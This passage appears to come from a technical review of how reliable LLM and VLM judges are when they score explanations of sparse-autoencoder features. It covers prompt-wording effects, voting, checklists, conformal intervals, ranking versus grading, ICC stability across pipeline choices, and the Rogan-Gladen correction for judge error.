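| Four | −31.3 | −26.0 | −23.0 |
| Five | −19.7 | −31.6 | −35.4 |

All six judges did worse with four or five criteria per call, plausibly because the evidence in the long coding records is scattered over tens of thousands of tokens. Performance might drop less for a short explanation and one photograph, as it did for the research reports. A grid of 24 photographs is more demanding, so anyone building a pipeline that asks about several labels for such a grid in one call should first compare the results with those from one call per label.

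Asking the same question several times and taking the majority verdict helps with random errors but not with a misread criterion. If p is the chance that one call gives the right verdict, the chance that most of three independent calls do is

p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

If each vote is independently correct with probability p, a majority of three votes is correct with probability 0.90 when p = 0.8, but only 0.10 when p = 0.2. On the coding records, three votes raised the accuracy of five judges by 0.4 to 2.3 points and of DeepSeek V4 Flash by 3.3 points. GPT-OSS-120B was 3.6 points less accurate with nine votes than with one. It was usually wrong on about a fifth of the criteria, and more votes made those errors more consistent.

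### Evidence from VLM judges

Few experiments change only the wording of a VLM judge's prompt. The closest ones change more than the wording. Khan and colleagues replaced a single score with scores for several criteria, and Cai and colleagues added cautionary sentences.

The results for text judges probably apply in part to VLM judges, because a change of wording mostly affects borderline verdicts, and many images are borderline cases. A judge that has to mark "patterned carpet" as present or absent might give either verdict for a plain rug with a striped border. How often this happens with current VLMs is unknown, so the figures for text judges can't replace measurements on VLMs.

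Researchers could run a detection test twice with each of two wordings, then subtract the agreement between repeats from the agreement between wordings, as Bellibatlu and colleagues do. They should also compare the number of 1s under each wording, because a shift in the decision criterion would change that number.

### One overall grade or a checklist

A rubric can ask for one overall grade or for answers to a list of yes-or-no questions. Suppose a photograph shows a dog on a carpet with a geometric pattern, next to a sofa, in daylight. A VLM correctly answers that the dog is lying on a patterned carpet, and gives this explanation:

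"The surface under the dog is woven and has a repeating geometric pattern."

This is accurate, and it supports the answer. Under an overall rubric in which 5 means accurate evidence for the answer and 3 means that an important detail is wrong, it gets a 5. Now compare it with a second explanation:

"A dog is lying beside a sofa in daylight, on a woven surface with a floral pattern."

The pattern isn't floral, so the overall grade is 3. A checklist gives a different result:

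| Question | First explanation | Second explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Does it mention the dog? | Yes | Yes |
| Does it place the dog in the room? | No | Yes |
| Does it mention the light? | No | Yes |
| Does it mention a pattern? | Yes | Yes |
| Does it describe the pattern correctly? | Yes | No |
| Total | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 |

The second explanation wins on the checklist because the choice of equal weights makes the sofa and the daylight count as much as the pattern, although they are irrelevant to the answer. If the last question counts w times as much as the others, the first explanation scores 2 + w and the second scores 4, so the first wins only if w is greater than 2.

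The checklist shows that the second explanation lost the point for the pattern, whereas a grade of 3 leaves the reason unclear. The checklist also lets people check each of the judge's answers separately.

A checklist may not be less sensitive to wording than a five-point grade. Suppose rewording changes each yes-or-no answer 6 percent of the time and a five-point grade 18 percent of the time, roughly the rates for factuality and coherence in the text study. If a changed grade moves by one step, which is a quarter of the scale, the grade moves by 4.5 percent of the scale on average. The total of a ten-question checklist moves by about 4.7 percent on average if the answers change independently and in either direction. The checklist would have an advantage only if its answers changed less often than assumed here.

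A checklist can also miss an error in the explanation as a whole. Consider a third explanation:

"A dog is lying beside a sofa in daylight, on a geometric pattern typical of vinyl flooring."

It gets 5 of 5, the best score of the three, but supports the wrong answer. A judge giving an overall grade might notice the conflict with "carpet" if the rubric mentions support for the answer. To catch the conflict, the checklist would need a question such as "Does the explanation favour carpet over other floor coverings?", and its designer would have to think of that question before seeing the explanation.

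Some qualities are hard to turn into yes-or-no questions. When Peng and colleagues built their benchmark, they removed criteria that depended on subjective preference or combined several independent conditions, because people couldn't label them reproducibly. That made the labels more reliable, but it means their accuracy figures don't cover judgements such as whether an explanation is convincing for the right reasons.

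## Why judges order answers better than they grade them

A judge that gives overall grades can put explanations in the right order and still get the grades wrong. Suppose a person and a VLM judge each grade five explanations from 1 to 5. The judge's grades are averages over several calls, so they can fall between whole numbers:

| Explanation | Person | Judge | Judge's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 3.0 | +2.0 |
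| B | 2 | 3.3 | +1.3 |
| C | 3 | 3.6 | +0.6 |
| D | 4 | 3.9 | −0.1 |
| E | 5 | 4.2 | −0.8 |

The judge orders the explanations perfectly and the correlation is 1, but its grades span only 1.2 points instead of four, and it gives the worst explanation a 3. If it rounded to whole numbers, its grades would be 3, 3, 4, 4 and 4, and four of the ten pairs would be ties.

Ordering can be easier than grading because some errors cancel. Write the judge's grade as

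g = q + b + e

where q is the explanation's true quality, b is an error shared by every explanation of the same image (the judge may be harsh about blurry photographs, say), and e is an error specific to this explanation. For two explanations of one image, the difference in grades is (q₁ − q₂) + (e₁ − e₂). The shared error drops out, but the specific errors remain. How much easier ordering is therefore depends on how much of the judge's error is shared.

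### Three judges compared with human grades

Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2026), in *VLM Judges Can Rank but Cannot Score*, tested three judges on 5,717 answers from the *MLLM-as-a-Judge* benchmark, covering 14 kinds of task. One person had graded each answer from 1 to 5. The judges were LLaVA-Critic-7B, a small open model trained for judging, Phi-4-reasoning-vision-15B, a general open model, and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The last row of the table is for a program that gives every answer a 4, worked out from the study's counts of human grades:

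| Judge | Same grade as the person (%) | Within one grade (%) | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Critic | 32.2 | 75.1 | 0.40 |
| Phi-4 | 34.2 | 76.1 | 0.30 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 32.1 | 70.3 | 0.46 |
| Always 4 | 31.3 | 76.4 | none |

The program does about as well as the judges on the first two measures because people gave most answers a 4 or a 5. Only the correlations show that the judges' grades contain information about quality.

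The judges' average grades also lean towards the middle of the scale:

| Human grade | LLaVA-Critic | Phi-4 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.73 | 2.98 | 1.89 |
| 2 | 3.21 | 3.13 | 2.43 |
| 3 | 3.79 | 3.34 | 3.23 |
| 4 | 4.10 | 3.65 | 3.85 |
| 5 | 4.26 | 3.96 | 4.13 |

This looks like the judge in the invented example, but the individual grades are distributed differently. LLaVA-Critic gave 33 percent of the worst answers a 1, only 17 percent a 3, and 37 percent a 4 or 5. Gemini favoured the ends of the scale, giving 62 percent of the worst answers a 1 and 11 percent a 5. An answer that deserves a 1 can only be graded too high, so any erratic judge's averages will lean towards the middle. Phi-4 comes closest to real compression, since 4 was its most common grade at every level of quality.

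### From a grade to an interval

Conformal prediction turns a judge's grade into an interval that contains the human grade with a chosen probability. Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, use the simplest version, on text:

1. Collect n answers that both a person and the judge have graded.
2. For each answer, compute the size of the judge's error, ignoring its sign.
3. Choose an acceptable miss rate α, sort the errors from smallest to largest, and take the one at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, as the cut-off q.
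4. For a new answer with grade g, report the interval from g − q to g + q, cut off at the ends of the scale.

With 99 graded answers and a miss rate of 10 percent, the cut-off is the 90th smallest error. In Kumar and colleagues' data, LLaVA-Critic was exactly right on 33 percent of answers, one grade off on 43 percent and two grades off on 16 percent, so the cut-off would be 2. The interval for a grade of 4 would then run from 2 to 5, and the interval for a grade of 3 would cover the whole scale and so rule nothing out.

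Kumar and colleagues mainly use a more refined method, one of several that *Analyzing Uncertainty of LLM-as-a-Judge* (Sheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested on text judges. A small neural network takes the probability that the judge gave to each grade from 1 to 5 and learns how these probabilities relate to human grades. The interval then covers the grades that are likely enough according to the network.

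This method corrects consistent errors. For the judge in the invented example, the network would learn that a 3.0 means a 1 and a 4.2 means a 5, and the intervals would be very narrow. Wide intervals therefore indicate inconsistent errors, which also distort the order of the answers unless every answer to a question has the same error.

The guarantee assumes exchangeability, meaning that shuffling the graded answers together with the new ones would not change their joint probability. This assumption fails if someone calibrates on photographs and then grades charts, if a different VLM writes the new answers, or if the judge's provider updates the model. It also fails if someone edits the judge's prompt or applies the intervals only to the highest-graded answers.

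Even when the assumption holds, the guarantee applies only on average across all answers. LLaVA-Critic's intervals were meant to contain the human grade 90 percent of the time. They did so for 99.7 percent of the answers that humans graded 3, but only 53.0 percent of those graded 1. Widening the intervals to whole grades raised coverage of the 1s to 88.9 percent. The intervals are therefore least reliable for bad explanations, which is a problem for a pipeline that needs to catch them.

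### How wide the intervals are

On the 1 to 5 scale, which spans 4 points, intervals at the 90 percent target averaged 3.05 points wide for LLaVA-Critic, 3.13 for Phi-4 and 2.85 for Gemini. A fixed interval from 2 to 5, which requires no judge, is 3 points wide and contains 88.8 percent of the human grades. Only Gemini's intervals were clearly better than this fixed interval.

The researchers also calibrated each task separately. To find tasks on which a judge ranks well but grades badly, they define a ranking-scoring gap:

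gap = |ρ| − (1 − w / 4)

where ρ is the correlation with human grades and w is the average width. These are some of the results for LLaVA-Critic:

| Task | Width | Correlation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image aesthetics (AesBench) | 2.08 | 0.40 | −0.08 |
| Wikipedia images (WIT) | 2.38 | 0.16 | −0.24 |
| Everyday photographs (COCO) | 2.43 | 0.36 | −0.03 |
| Charts (ChartQA) | 3.08 | 0.51 | 0.28 |
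| Mathematics with images (MathVista) | 3.37 | 0.38 | 0.22 |
| AI-generated images (DiffusionDB) | 3.41 | 0.09 | −0.06 |
| Infographics (InfographicsVQA) | 3.50 | 0.41 | 0.29 |

The intervals cover 52 percent of the scale for aesthetics and 88 percent for infographics. The abstract's figures of about 40 and 70 percent come from dividing by 5, the number of grades, instead of by the span of 4. The order of the tasks by interval width was similar for all three judges, so the width depends a lot on the task.

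Kumar and colleagues conclude from the positive gaps that judges can order answers about charts and infographics but can't grade them reliably. The gap is weak evidence for this, because it is 0 both for a perfect judge (ρ = 1, w = 0) and for a useless one (ρ = 0, w = 4). A high correlation and a wide interval also go together more easily than the paper suggests. Once a judge with correlation ρ has given its grade, the best straight-line prediction of the human grade still leaves a fraction

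√(1 − ρ²)

of the original spread. For charts this is 86 percent. Answers about charts tend to be plainly right or wrong, so their human grades may be widely spread to begin with. That would produce both the higher correlation and the wider interval, even if the judge were no better at ordering than at grading.

### How much of the width comes from the human grades

If the one person who graded an answer was careless or had unusual taste, the judge appears to make an error and the interval widens. The researchers therefore repeated the test on Polaris, a set of captions where each human grade is the average of grades from at least three people. LLaVA-Critic's average interval width fell from 3.05 to 0.68, and its correlation rose from 0.40 to 0.91.

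Averaging can explain only part of the drop in width from 3.05 to 0.68. If people's errors are independent, averaging three grades makes the error about 1.7 (√3) times smaller than that of a single grade. Even if human error accounted for the whole width of 3.05, three annotators would reduce it only to about 1.8, and reaching 0.68 would take about 20 annotators.

Many of the captions were also very easy to grade. LLaVA-Critic matched the human grade on 99.6 percent of the captions that people graded 1, but on at most 64 percent of those at any other grade. Since it matched the human grade on 80.9 percent of captions overall, people must have graded at least 47 percent of the captions 1. On captions that people graded 3, it agreed only 32 percent of the time, no better than on the original benchmark as a whole.

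The results also depend on the judge. On a sample of 924 captions from the same set, Phi-4 had a correlation of 0.13 and an average width of 3.60. Having several people regrade the original answers would be the clearest way to isolate the effect of single annotators.

Text summaries show how much the method can matter. Both Sheng and colleagues and Gupta and Kumar tested GPT-4o mini on summaries that three people had graded. For fluency, the average width with the trained method was 0.92, but the simple method's intervals contained 4.99 of the 5 possible grades on average. Nearly all the summaries are fluent, so a network can learn to predict high grades whatever the judge outputs, whereas the simple method centres each interval on the judge's own grade. (The two studies also used different prompts and samples.)

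### How well the judges really rank

The correlations of 0.30 to 0.46 are modest, so the claim that these judges can rank needs qualifying. If the grades followed a normal distribution, a judge with correlation ρ would put two random answers in the right order with probability

½ + arcsin(ρ) / π

which is 60 to 65 percent for these judges, compared with 50 for guessing. The study's counts of how often each judge gave each grade allow a more direct estimate. The table shows what happens, in percent, when one answer with a human grade of 5 meets one with a lower grade:

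| Judge | 5 against 1: right / tie / wrong | 5 against 4: right / tie / wrong |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Critic | 70 / 18 / 12 | 36 / 36 / 28 |
| Phi-4 | 57 / 25 / 17 | 42 / 38 / 21 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 78 / 15 / 8 | 37 / 38 / 25 |

The judges usually tell excellent answers from terrible ones, but they often tie or reverse answers that are one grade apart.

These pairs mix answers to different questions, while a pipeline usually chooses among explanations of the same thing. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) measured the difference on text by having GPT-5 grade four responses to each of 5,000 prompts. GPT-5's grades had a correlation of 0.47 with reference scores overall, but only 0.27 among responses to the same prompt. Much of the overall correlation came from agreement about which prompts tended to get good responses. GPT-5 could give any grade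 from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 different values, and 67 percent of pairs were ties. Its top choice was the best response 31.6 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for guessing.

Asking the judge to compare two responses directly worked much better than having it grade each one. On 7,000 pairs, ties fell from 60 to 4 percent. Choosing by grades achieved 21 percent of the improvement that perfect choices would have made over random ones, while direct comparison achieved 61 percent. The pairs included 500 very easy ones. The advantage was also less consistent when the judge had to find the best of four responses.

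For images, Chen and colleagues found a correlation of 0.49 between GPT-4V's grades and human grades. By the formula above, that implies the grades put about 66 percent of pairs in the right order. In direct comparisons, GPT-4V's accuracy was 63.6 percent with ties included and 77.3 percent without them, but leaving out ties removes many of the closest pairs.

### Results with newer judges

Results from the three judges in Kumar and colleagues' study are weak evidence about the strongest current models, and the evidence on newer models is less direct. *Multi-Dimensional Comparative Scale Construction for Efficient Personalized Subjective Judgment in High-Traffic Applications* (2026) gave GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash screenshots and profiles of the people whose ratings they had to match. Agreement with the human order was 0 to 4 percentage points higher with direct comparison than with grades.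 For GPT-5.4, for example, it rose from 68.3 to 70.1 percent. That is a much smaller gain than Landesberg found.

Comparison can even be less stable than grading. In *The Image Reconstruction Game* (2026), GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 graded how similar two images were, and their grades correlated at 0.76. When they chose which of two images was closer to a target, they agreed only 62 percent of the time, while random choices would agree about half the time.

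Rankings of whole systems are much more stable than judgments of single items, because averaging over many items reduces random error. In *ComplexIF* (2026), a text benchmark, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 agreed only moderately on single items but ranked 14 models almost identically (a rank correlation of 0.98). Suppose one VLM's explanations are always 0.3 grades better than another's, and the judge's errors are independent with a standard deviation of 1.2. The judge picks the better VLM 57 percent of the time with one explanation from each, and more than 99 percent of the time with 200 from each. A bias towards one of the VLMs would not average out.

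### Thresholds and choices

Many explanation pipelines keep only the explanations above a fixed grade, such as 4. That rule depends on absolute grades. Applied to the answers in Kumar and colleagues' study, it would have these results, in percent:

| Judge | Answers kept | Kept answers that people gave a 4 or 5 | Human 1s that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Critic | 70 | 64 | 37 |
| Phi-4 | 63 | 64 | 47 |
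| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 54 | 70 | 17 |

People gave 54 percent of all the answers a 4 or 5, so the filter raises the share of good answers by only 9 to 16 points. With Phi-4, nearly half of the worst answers pass the filter.

A threshold can also stop working when the judge changes. In *TRACE* (2026), GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 graded the text output of six recommendation systems. Both judges ranked the systems similarly, but GPT-4o's averages were between 3.0 and 3.3, while Claude's were between 1.6 and 1.7. A threshold of 2.5 would accept all six systems with GPT-4o as the judge and none with Claude.

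Choosing the better of two explanations avoids this problem because the judge only has to order them. But both may be wrong, so the choice doesn't show whether either is good enough. A pipeline that needs a minimum standard could have people pick a barely acceptable explanation, then ask the judge whether each new explanation of the same images is better. Errors the judge makes about both explanations would then cancel, but the judge could still misread a detail that only one of them mentions.

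## How much of a score comes from the pipeline itself

Suppose one team publishes a detection score of 0.90 for a "patterned carpet" feature, and another team rebuilds the pipeline for the same feature with a different photo collection, different examples and a different describer, and ends up with a slightly different label. If the second team gets 0.60, the published 0.90 depended heavily on the first team's choices.

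To measure how much such choices matter, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, changed them one at a time. The study covers only text features, and a single judge, Gemini Flash, did all the scoring, so it can't show what happens when the judge changes. The features are sparse-autoencoder units from two language models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B. The researchers varied:

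- the corpus, with four collections of passages ranging from general web text to computer code
- the draw, with five random sets of ten passages from the 100 that activate the feature most
- the describer, which was either Gemini Flash or GPT-4o mini
- the wording, with three paraphrases of each description

They computed detection, simulation and fuzzing scores each time, plus a score called purity. For purity, the judge rates how clearly each passage expresses the description. The score is high if passages that clearly express it activate the feature more strongly than passages that don't.

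### Intraclass correlation

The study's main measure is the intraclass correlation (ICC):

ICC = variance between features / (variance between features + variance within a feature)

Variance within a feature is how much the same feature's score changes from run to run. An ICC of 1 means every feature gets the same score in every run, while an ICC near 0 means a feature's score in one run barely predicts its score in the next.

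Here are three hypothetical features with one original run and two possible repeats:

| Feature | Original run | Repeat A | Repeat B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patterned carpet | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Sofa | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Lamp | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Average | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

With repeat A, the features' own averages are 0.85, 0.60 and 0.35, which have a variance of 0.0625. The variance of two scores is half their squared difference, so the variances within the features are 0.005, 0 and 0.005, or 0.0033 on average. Half of that also ends up in the features' averages, because each is based on two scores. Subtracting it leaves 0.0608 between features, and

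ICC = 0.0608 / (0.0608 + 0.0033) ≈ 0.95

The same calculation gives −0.29 for repeat B. A negative estimate means a feature's scores differ more than chance would predict, and in practice it counts as no consistency. The average is 0.6 in all three runs, so a paper that reported only averages would make repeat B look as good as repeat A.

### What happened to the scores

These are the study's ICCs, with Pythia first and Apertus second. By a common rule of thumb, an ICC of 0.75 or more is good and one below 0.5 is poor.

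| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 0.03 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.41 | 0.08 / 0.02 | 0.12 / 0.11 |
| Random draw | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.35 / 0.16 | −0.01 / −0.08 |
| Describer | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.30 / 0.13 | 0.48 / 0.29 |
| Wording | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.24 / 0.27 | 0.65 / 0.85 |

Detection scores stay fairly consistent when the describer changes, but they are almost completely inconsistent when the passages are redrawn. The judge gets the same test passages when only the describer or the wording changes. A new draw changes the describer's examples and apparently the test passages too.

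The detection test also used only ten active and ten silent passages per feature. If the judge's answers behaved like independent coin flips, chance alone would give the scores a standard deviation of about 0.07 or more, which is larger than the 0.05 to 0.06 measured across features within each draw. Real differences between features may exist, but a test this small can hardly detect them.

Averaging over several draws would help. If r is the ICC for one draw, the ICC for an average over m draws is

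m × r / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

Ten draws would raise detection from 0.18 to about 0.68 for Pythia and from 0.07 to about 0.43 for Apertus, at ten times the cost.

Fuzzing is unreliable whichever part of the pipeline changes, even the wording of the prompt. But its average scores here were only 0.51 to 0.57, and guessing would score 0.5. Paulo and colleagues got a median of 0.76 with their own fuzzing pipeline, so the poor result may reflect this version of the test more than fuzzing in general.

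### A shift shared by every feature

Van der Ben and colleagues describe average scores as stable in most conditions. That holds for detection, where Pythia's averages for the five draws are all between 0.61 and 0.63. It doesn't hold for simulation:

| Draw | Pythia | Apertus |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.21 |
| 2 | 0.52 | 0.46 |
| 3 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| 4 | −0.12 | −0.13 |

Chance variation can't explain these swings. With passages drawn independently for each of about 240 features, Pythia's average would typically move by only about 0.02. The two models' averages also rise and fall together, even though the models have different features.

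Something in the software probably affected all the features in a draw the same way. For example, a fixed random seed could have put the passages in the same order of strength for every feature. A judge that tends to predict more activity for passages early in the list would then do well in some draws and badly in others. The paper doesn't discuss the pattern.

A shift shared by all features lowers the ICC for draws, which counts it as inconsistency. Removing the shift using the published averages and standard deviations raises Pythia's ICC for simulation from −0.02 to roughly 0.1, but the order of the features was still close to random.

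### Why the list of best features changes

People often use scores to pick features, for instance to steer a model or to inspect by hand. The study therefore measured how much the ten highest-scoring features overlap between runs, as a multiple of chance. For Pythia, its figures correspond to roughly these numbers of features that stay in the top ten:

| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
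|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 0.4 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Random draw | 0.3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Describer | 4 | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| Wording | 7 | 9 | 3 | 9 |

If a team drew new passages and again picked the ten best features by detection score, about nine of the ten would change. Random picks would share about 0.4 or 0.5 features on average.

The average score doesn't show how large the errors in individual scores are, because independent errors mostly cancel. If each feature's score is off by 0.06 at random, the average over 240 features is off by only about 0.004. Errors affect a list of the best features more than most results, because they don't cancel there and a feature can reach the top through a lucky error.

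When the describer changes, detection scores have an ICC of 0.75, but only one of the top ten features stays in the top ten. Each feature is scored on ten active and ten silent passages, so scores move in steps of 0.05 and many features probably tie for the top places. The top ten then depends partly on how the program breaks ties.

### Similar descriptions with different scores

The similarity of descriptions from different runs is a poor guide to whether a score can be trusted. Van der Ben and colleagues compared descriptions using a standard measure of similarity in meaning, on which identical texts score 1. Pythia's descriptions averaged 0.89 across different draws and 0.85 across different describers, although changing the draw did far more damage to the scores than changing the describer.

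One Pythia feature got nearly the same description in all five draws, and three of the five were exactly "Algebraic equations, variable assignments, and mathematical expressions". Yet its simulation score ranged from −0.18 to 0.73. The variation in simulation scores must come from the test, since the descriptions barely changed. Much of it is the shared shift, because four of the five scores are within 0.1 of their draw's average. The feature's detection score was 0.65 in every draw.

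The similarity measure also doesn't reliably show whether descriptions mean the same thing. For one Apertus feature, the descriptions from different corpora were about titles and headings, the ends of phrases, the passive voice and assembly code, but their average similarity was 0.81.

### Pipeline choices and autoencoder designs

Researchers often use these scores to argue that one design of sparse autoencoder gives clearer features than another. The study compared three designs and estimated how much of the variation in scores comes from the design and how much from each of four pipeline choices. For simulation on Pythia, the draw accounts for 50 percent, the corpus for 38, the describer for 5, the wording for 4 and the design for 2. The design's share is largest for detection on Apertus, at 15 percent, but the corpus accounts for 46 percent there. The paper's main text gives somewhat different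 percentages from its appendix. For every score and both models, the four pipeline choices together account for more of the variation than the design does.

The comparison is uneven. The percentages add up to about 100 and leave no share for lasting differences between features, so they can't be shares of all the variation. Two autoencoders also have different features, so a change of design can only show up in the overall distribution of scores, while a change of corpus can show up in each feature separately. Design matters about as much as corpus in the average simulation scores on Pythia, which range from 0.60 to 0.76 across the three designs and from 0.57 to 0.71 across the four corpora.

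The study gives good reason to distrust comparisons between papers that use different pipelines. Even within the study, the same Apertus autoencoder, with the same corpus and describer, had an average detection score of 0.69 in one experiment and 0.62 in another, perhaps because the experiments sampled different features. That gap is about as large as the largest difference between designs. But the evidence is too weak to conclude that design hardly matters when the pipeline stays the same.

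Van der Ben and colleagues suggest that papers report the corpus, how examples were chosen, the number of draws, the describer and at least one measure of stability. Their checklist leaves out the judge and its prompt, which can also change a score.

### Two objections

Differences in a feature's label or score across corpora might reflect a real property of the feature rather than a fault in the score. For example, a feature that responds to both living-room carpets and woven baskets should get different labels, and perhaps different scores, on photographs of homes and of markets. In the study, one feature's description changed from diseases to computer viruses on the code corpus, but its simulation score stayed high on all four corpora, which suggests that the feature responds to a broad concept of infection.

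The researchers reply that scores also disagree between two collections of general web text, where specialisation should matter little. The overlap they cite for this pair equals their table's average over all pairs of corpora, so it is weak support. The results for the draw are stronger evidence because the corpus stays the same.

A reliable score also isn't necessarily valid, as the paper acknowledges. If a judge makes the same misreadings in every run, the ICC could be close to 1 even if every label is wrong. But a score with an ICC near 0 can't identify good features, however well designed it is.

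### What should carry over to images

The arithmetic of small tests and averages applies to images as well. The exact ICCs may not. Meissen and colleagues' detection test has about ten times as many items as the one for text, and redrawing the test images gave their average over 512 face features a standard deviation of 0.33 points. If the features' errors were independent, a single feature's score would have a standard deviation of about

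0.33 × √512 ≈ 7.5 points

The features differ from each other by much more, with a standard deviation of roughly 23 points judging by how many scored above 75 percent. That implies an ICC of about

1 − (7.5 / 23)² ≈ 0.89

This rough estimate suggests that a larger test can make detection scores much more consistent, but it covers only new test images. The consistency of individual scores is still untested when the describer gets new example images or the whole dataset changes. These changes could have a large effect, since the choice of example and contrast images moves even the averages by several points.

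### Comparing scores for vision autoencoders

Large differences between autoencoders can affect scores more than some pipeline choices do. Chiaburu and colleagues used one caption-based simulation pipeline for three autoencoder designs, three vision models and three datasets. Averaged over the nine combinations of vision model and dataset, the designs scored 0.08, 0.26 and 0.35. That range is wider than the 0.20 to 0.35 they got by changing the Gemma model that wrote and tested the explanations. The designs also differed in the share of features active at once, from about 50 percent to less than 1 percent, so the gap may not come from the design.

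They also compared this score with the Monosemanticity Score, which uses another vision model to measure how similar the images that activate a feature are, and needs no describer or judge. The two scores ranked the designs very differently. The design with the best average in simulation had the lowest Monosemanticity Score in all nine combinations.

The researchers' formula for the Monosemanticity Score offers a simpler explanation for such disagreements than their conclusion that no single measure captures interpretability. The formula divides by the number of all image pairs, including pairs on which the feature is inactive. A feature that is active on 1 percent of images can therefore score at most about 0.0001, even if all those images show the same object. The design with the lowest scores also had the fewest active features.

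A small comparison with people was more encouraging. Sixteen participants described two features and predicted their activity on new images. Across 14 images, the participants' scores correlated with the automatic ones at 0.62 (95 percent confidence interval 0.13 to 0.87). The two sets of scores agreed somewhat on which images are easy to predict, but two features are too few to test whether the automatic score ranks features correctly.

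Other studies avoid the describer and judge by using existing labels. Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, looked for features whose image classes fill a whole category in WordNet, a dictionary that arranges concepts in a hierarchy. A feature that responds to every class of whale and nothing else would get a perfect score. Of 491,520 autoencoder features, 479 covered more than 99 percent of a category, compared with 6 of the same number of random directions. Another team could reproduce this count without having to match a prompt, but like *Network Dissection*, the method can't find a concept that the labels lack.

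*Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas and colleagues, 2026) matches features to attributes that people have marked in images. Several features can together match one attribute, because an autoencoder may split patterned carpet, for example, into floral and geometric kinds. The paper then tests each match on pairs of synthetic images that differ in one attribute, such as a bird with a plain or a striped belly. The matched features should switch on when the attribute is present and off when it is absent. A feature that responds to something that often appears with the attribute, such as dogs with carpets, should not change.

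Larger autoencoders matched the annotations better but tended to respond less well to the changed images. Part of the better match is due to chance, since a larger autoencoder has more features to choose from. The study corrects for this by subtracting the score of an untrained autoencoder with random weights.

They also used untrained autoencoders to check their measures. Of the measures they examined, only their matching score and their test on changed images reliably separated trained autoencoders from untrained ones. One could check a describer and judge the same way, by having them label and score the features of an untrained autoencoder. If those features scored about as well as those of a trained autoencoder, most of the score would come from the pipeline.

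## Checking and correcting a judge against human labels

Features from an untrained autoencoder can reveal that a pipeline rewards meaningless labels, but they don't show how often the judge misreads an image. To measure that, people have to answer the judge's question about some of the same images. For a detection test, the procedure could be:

1. Draw a random sample of image-and-label pairs from the pipeline's own output. Sample active and silent images separately, and do the same for each kind of concept, such as objects, textures and lighting.
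2. Ask several people whether each image shows what the label describes, without showing them the judge's answer or the feature's activity.
3. Settle disagreements by a rule chosen in advance, and keep the individual answers.
4. Estimate the judge's sensitivity and specificity for each group.
5. Correct the judge's rates, and report an interval that reflects both the number of images judged and the number labelled by hand.

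The sample has to come from the pipeline's own output because a judge that does well on clear benchmark photographs may do worse on a rug half hidden by a sofa. Hiding the judge's answer from labellers matters because people tend to go along with a verdict they can see. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), which checks whether language models recommend items that aren't in a catalogue, showed the judge's verdict on its labelling form. Its sample gave it only a 35 percent chance of detecting a ten-point effect, so it couldn't rule out that seeing the verdict influenced the labellers.

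The same study shows why reports should include both sensitivity and specificity. Its judge made 8 false positives and 16 false negatives, which partly cancelled, so the overall rate was off by only 4 points. They might not cancel on data with a different mix of right and wrong items.

### The Rogan-Gladen correction

Let θ be the true share of images that show the concept, and let s and t be the judge's sensitivity and specificity. As in the earlier formula for active and silent images, the observed share of 1s is

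p = (1 − t) + θ(s + t − 1)

Solving for θ gives

θ = (p + t − 1) / (s + t − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. It requires s + t to be greater than 1, which means the judge does better than guessing.

In the earlier carpet example, the judge had a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.9. It would mark 76.5 percent of the active images as showing patterned carpet, so the corrected share is

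θ = (0.765 + 0.9 − 1) / (0.8 + 0.9 − 1) = 0.665 / 0.7 = 0.95

It would also mark 13.5 percent of the silent images, which corrects to 5 percent. The correction raises the balanced accuracy from 0.815 to 0.95, the score a perfect judge would have given.

Using the same error rates for active and silent images can make a bad score worse. In the test set where no image contains a dog, the judge reports "dog fur" in 70 percent of the active images and 5 percent of the silent ones, so its false-alarm rate over the whole set is 37.5 percent. If it recognises 90 percent of dogs in other photographs, correcting with these shared rates turns a balanced accuracy of 0.825 into 1.12, which is above the maximum of 1. With separate false-alarm rates, the corrected share of images with dog fur is 0 in both groups and the score is 0.5, which is correct because the label applies to none of the images.

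### How uncertain the corrected score is

The human labels add uncertainty of their own. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the variance of the corrected rate as approximately

[p(1 − p) / n + (1 − θ)² t(1 − t) / m₀ + θ² s(1 − s) / m₁] / (s + t − 1)²

where n is the number of images the judge marked, and m₁ and m₀ are the numbers of hand-labelled images with and without the concept. With 100 of each, the observed rate of 0.765 has a 95 percent margin of about ±0.08, and the corrected rate of 0.95 has one of ±0.16. Even with unlimited images for the judge, the margin would still be ±0.11, because the 200 human labels leave s and t uncertain.

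Dividing by s + t − 1 also magnifies every error. A 2-point error in the observed rate becomes about 3 points when the divisor is 0.7 and 10 points when it is 0.2.

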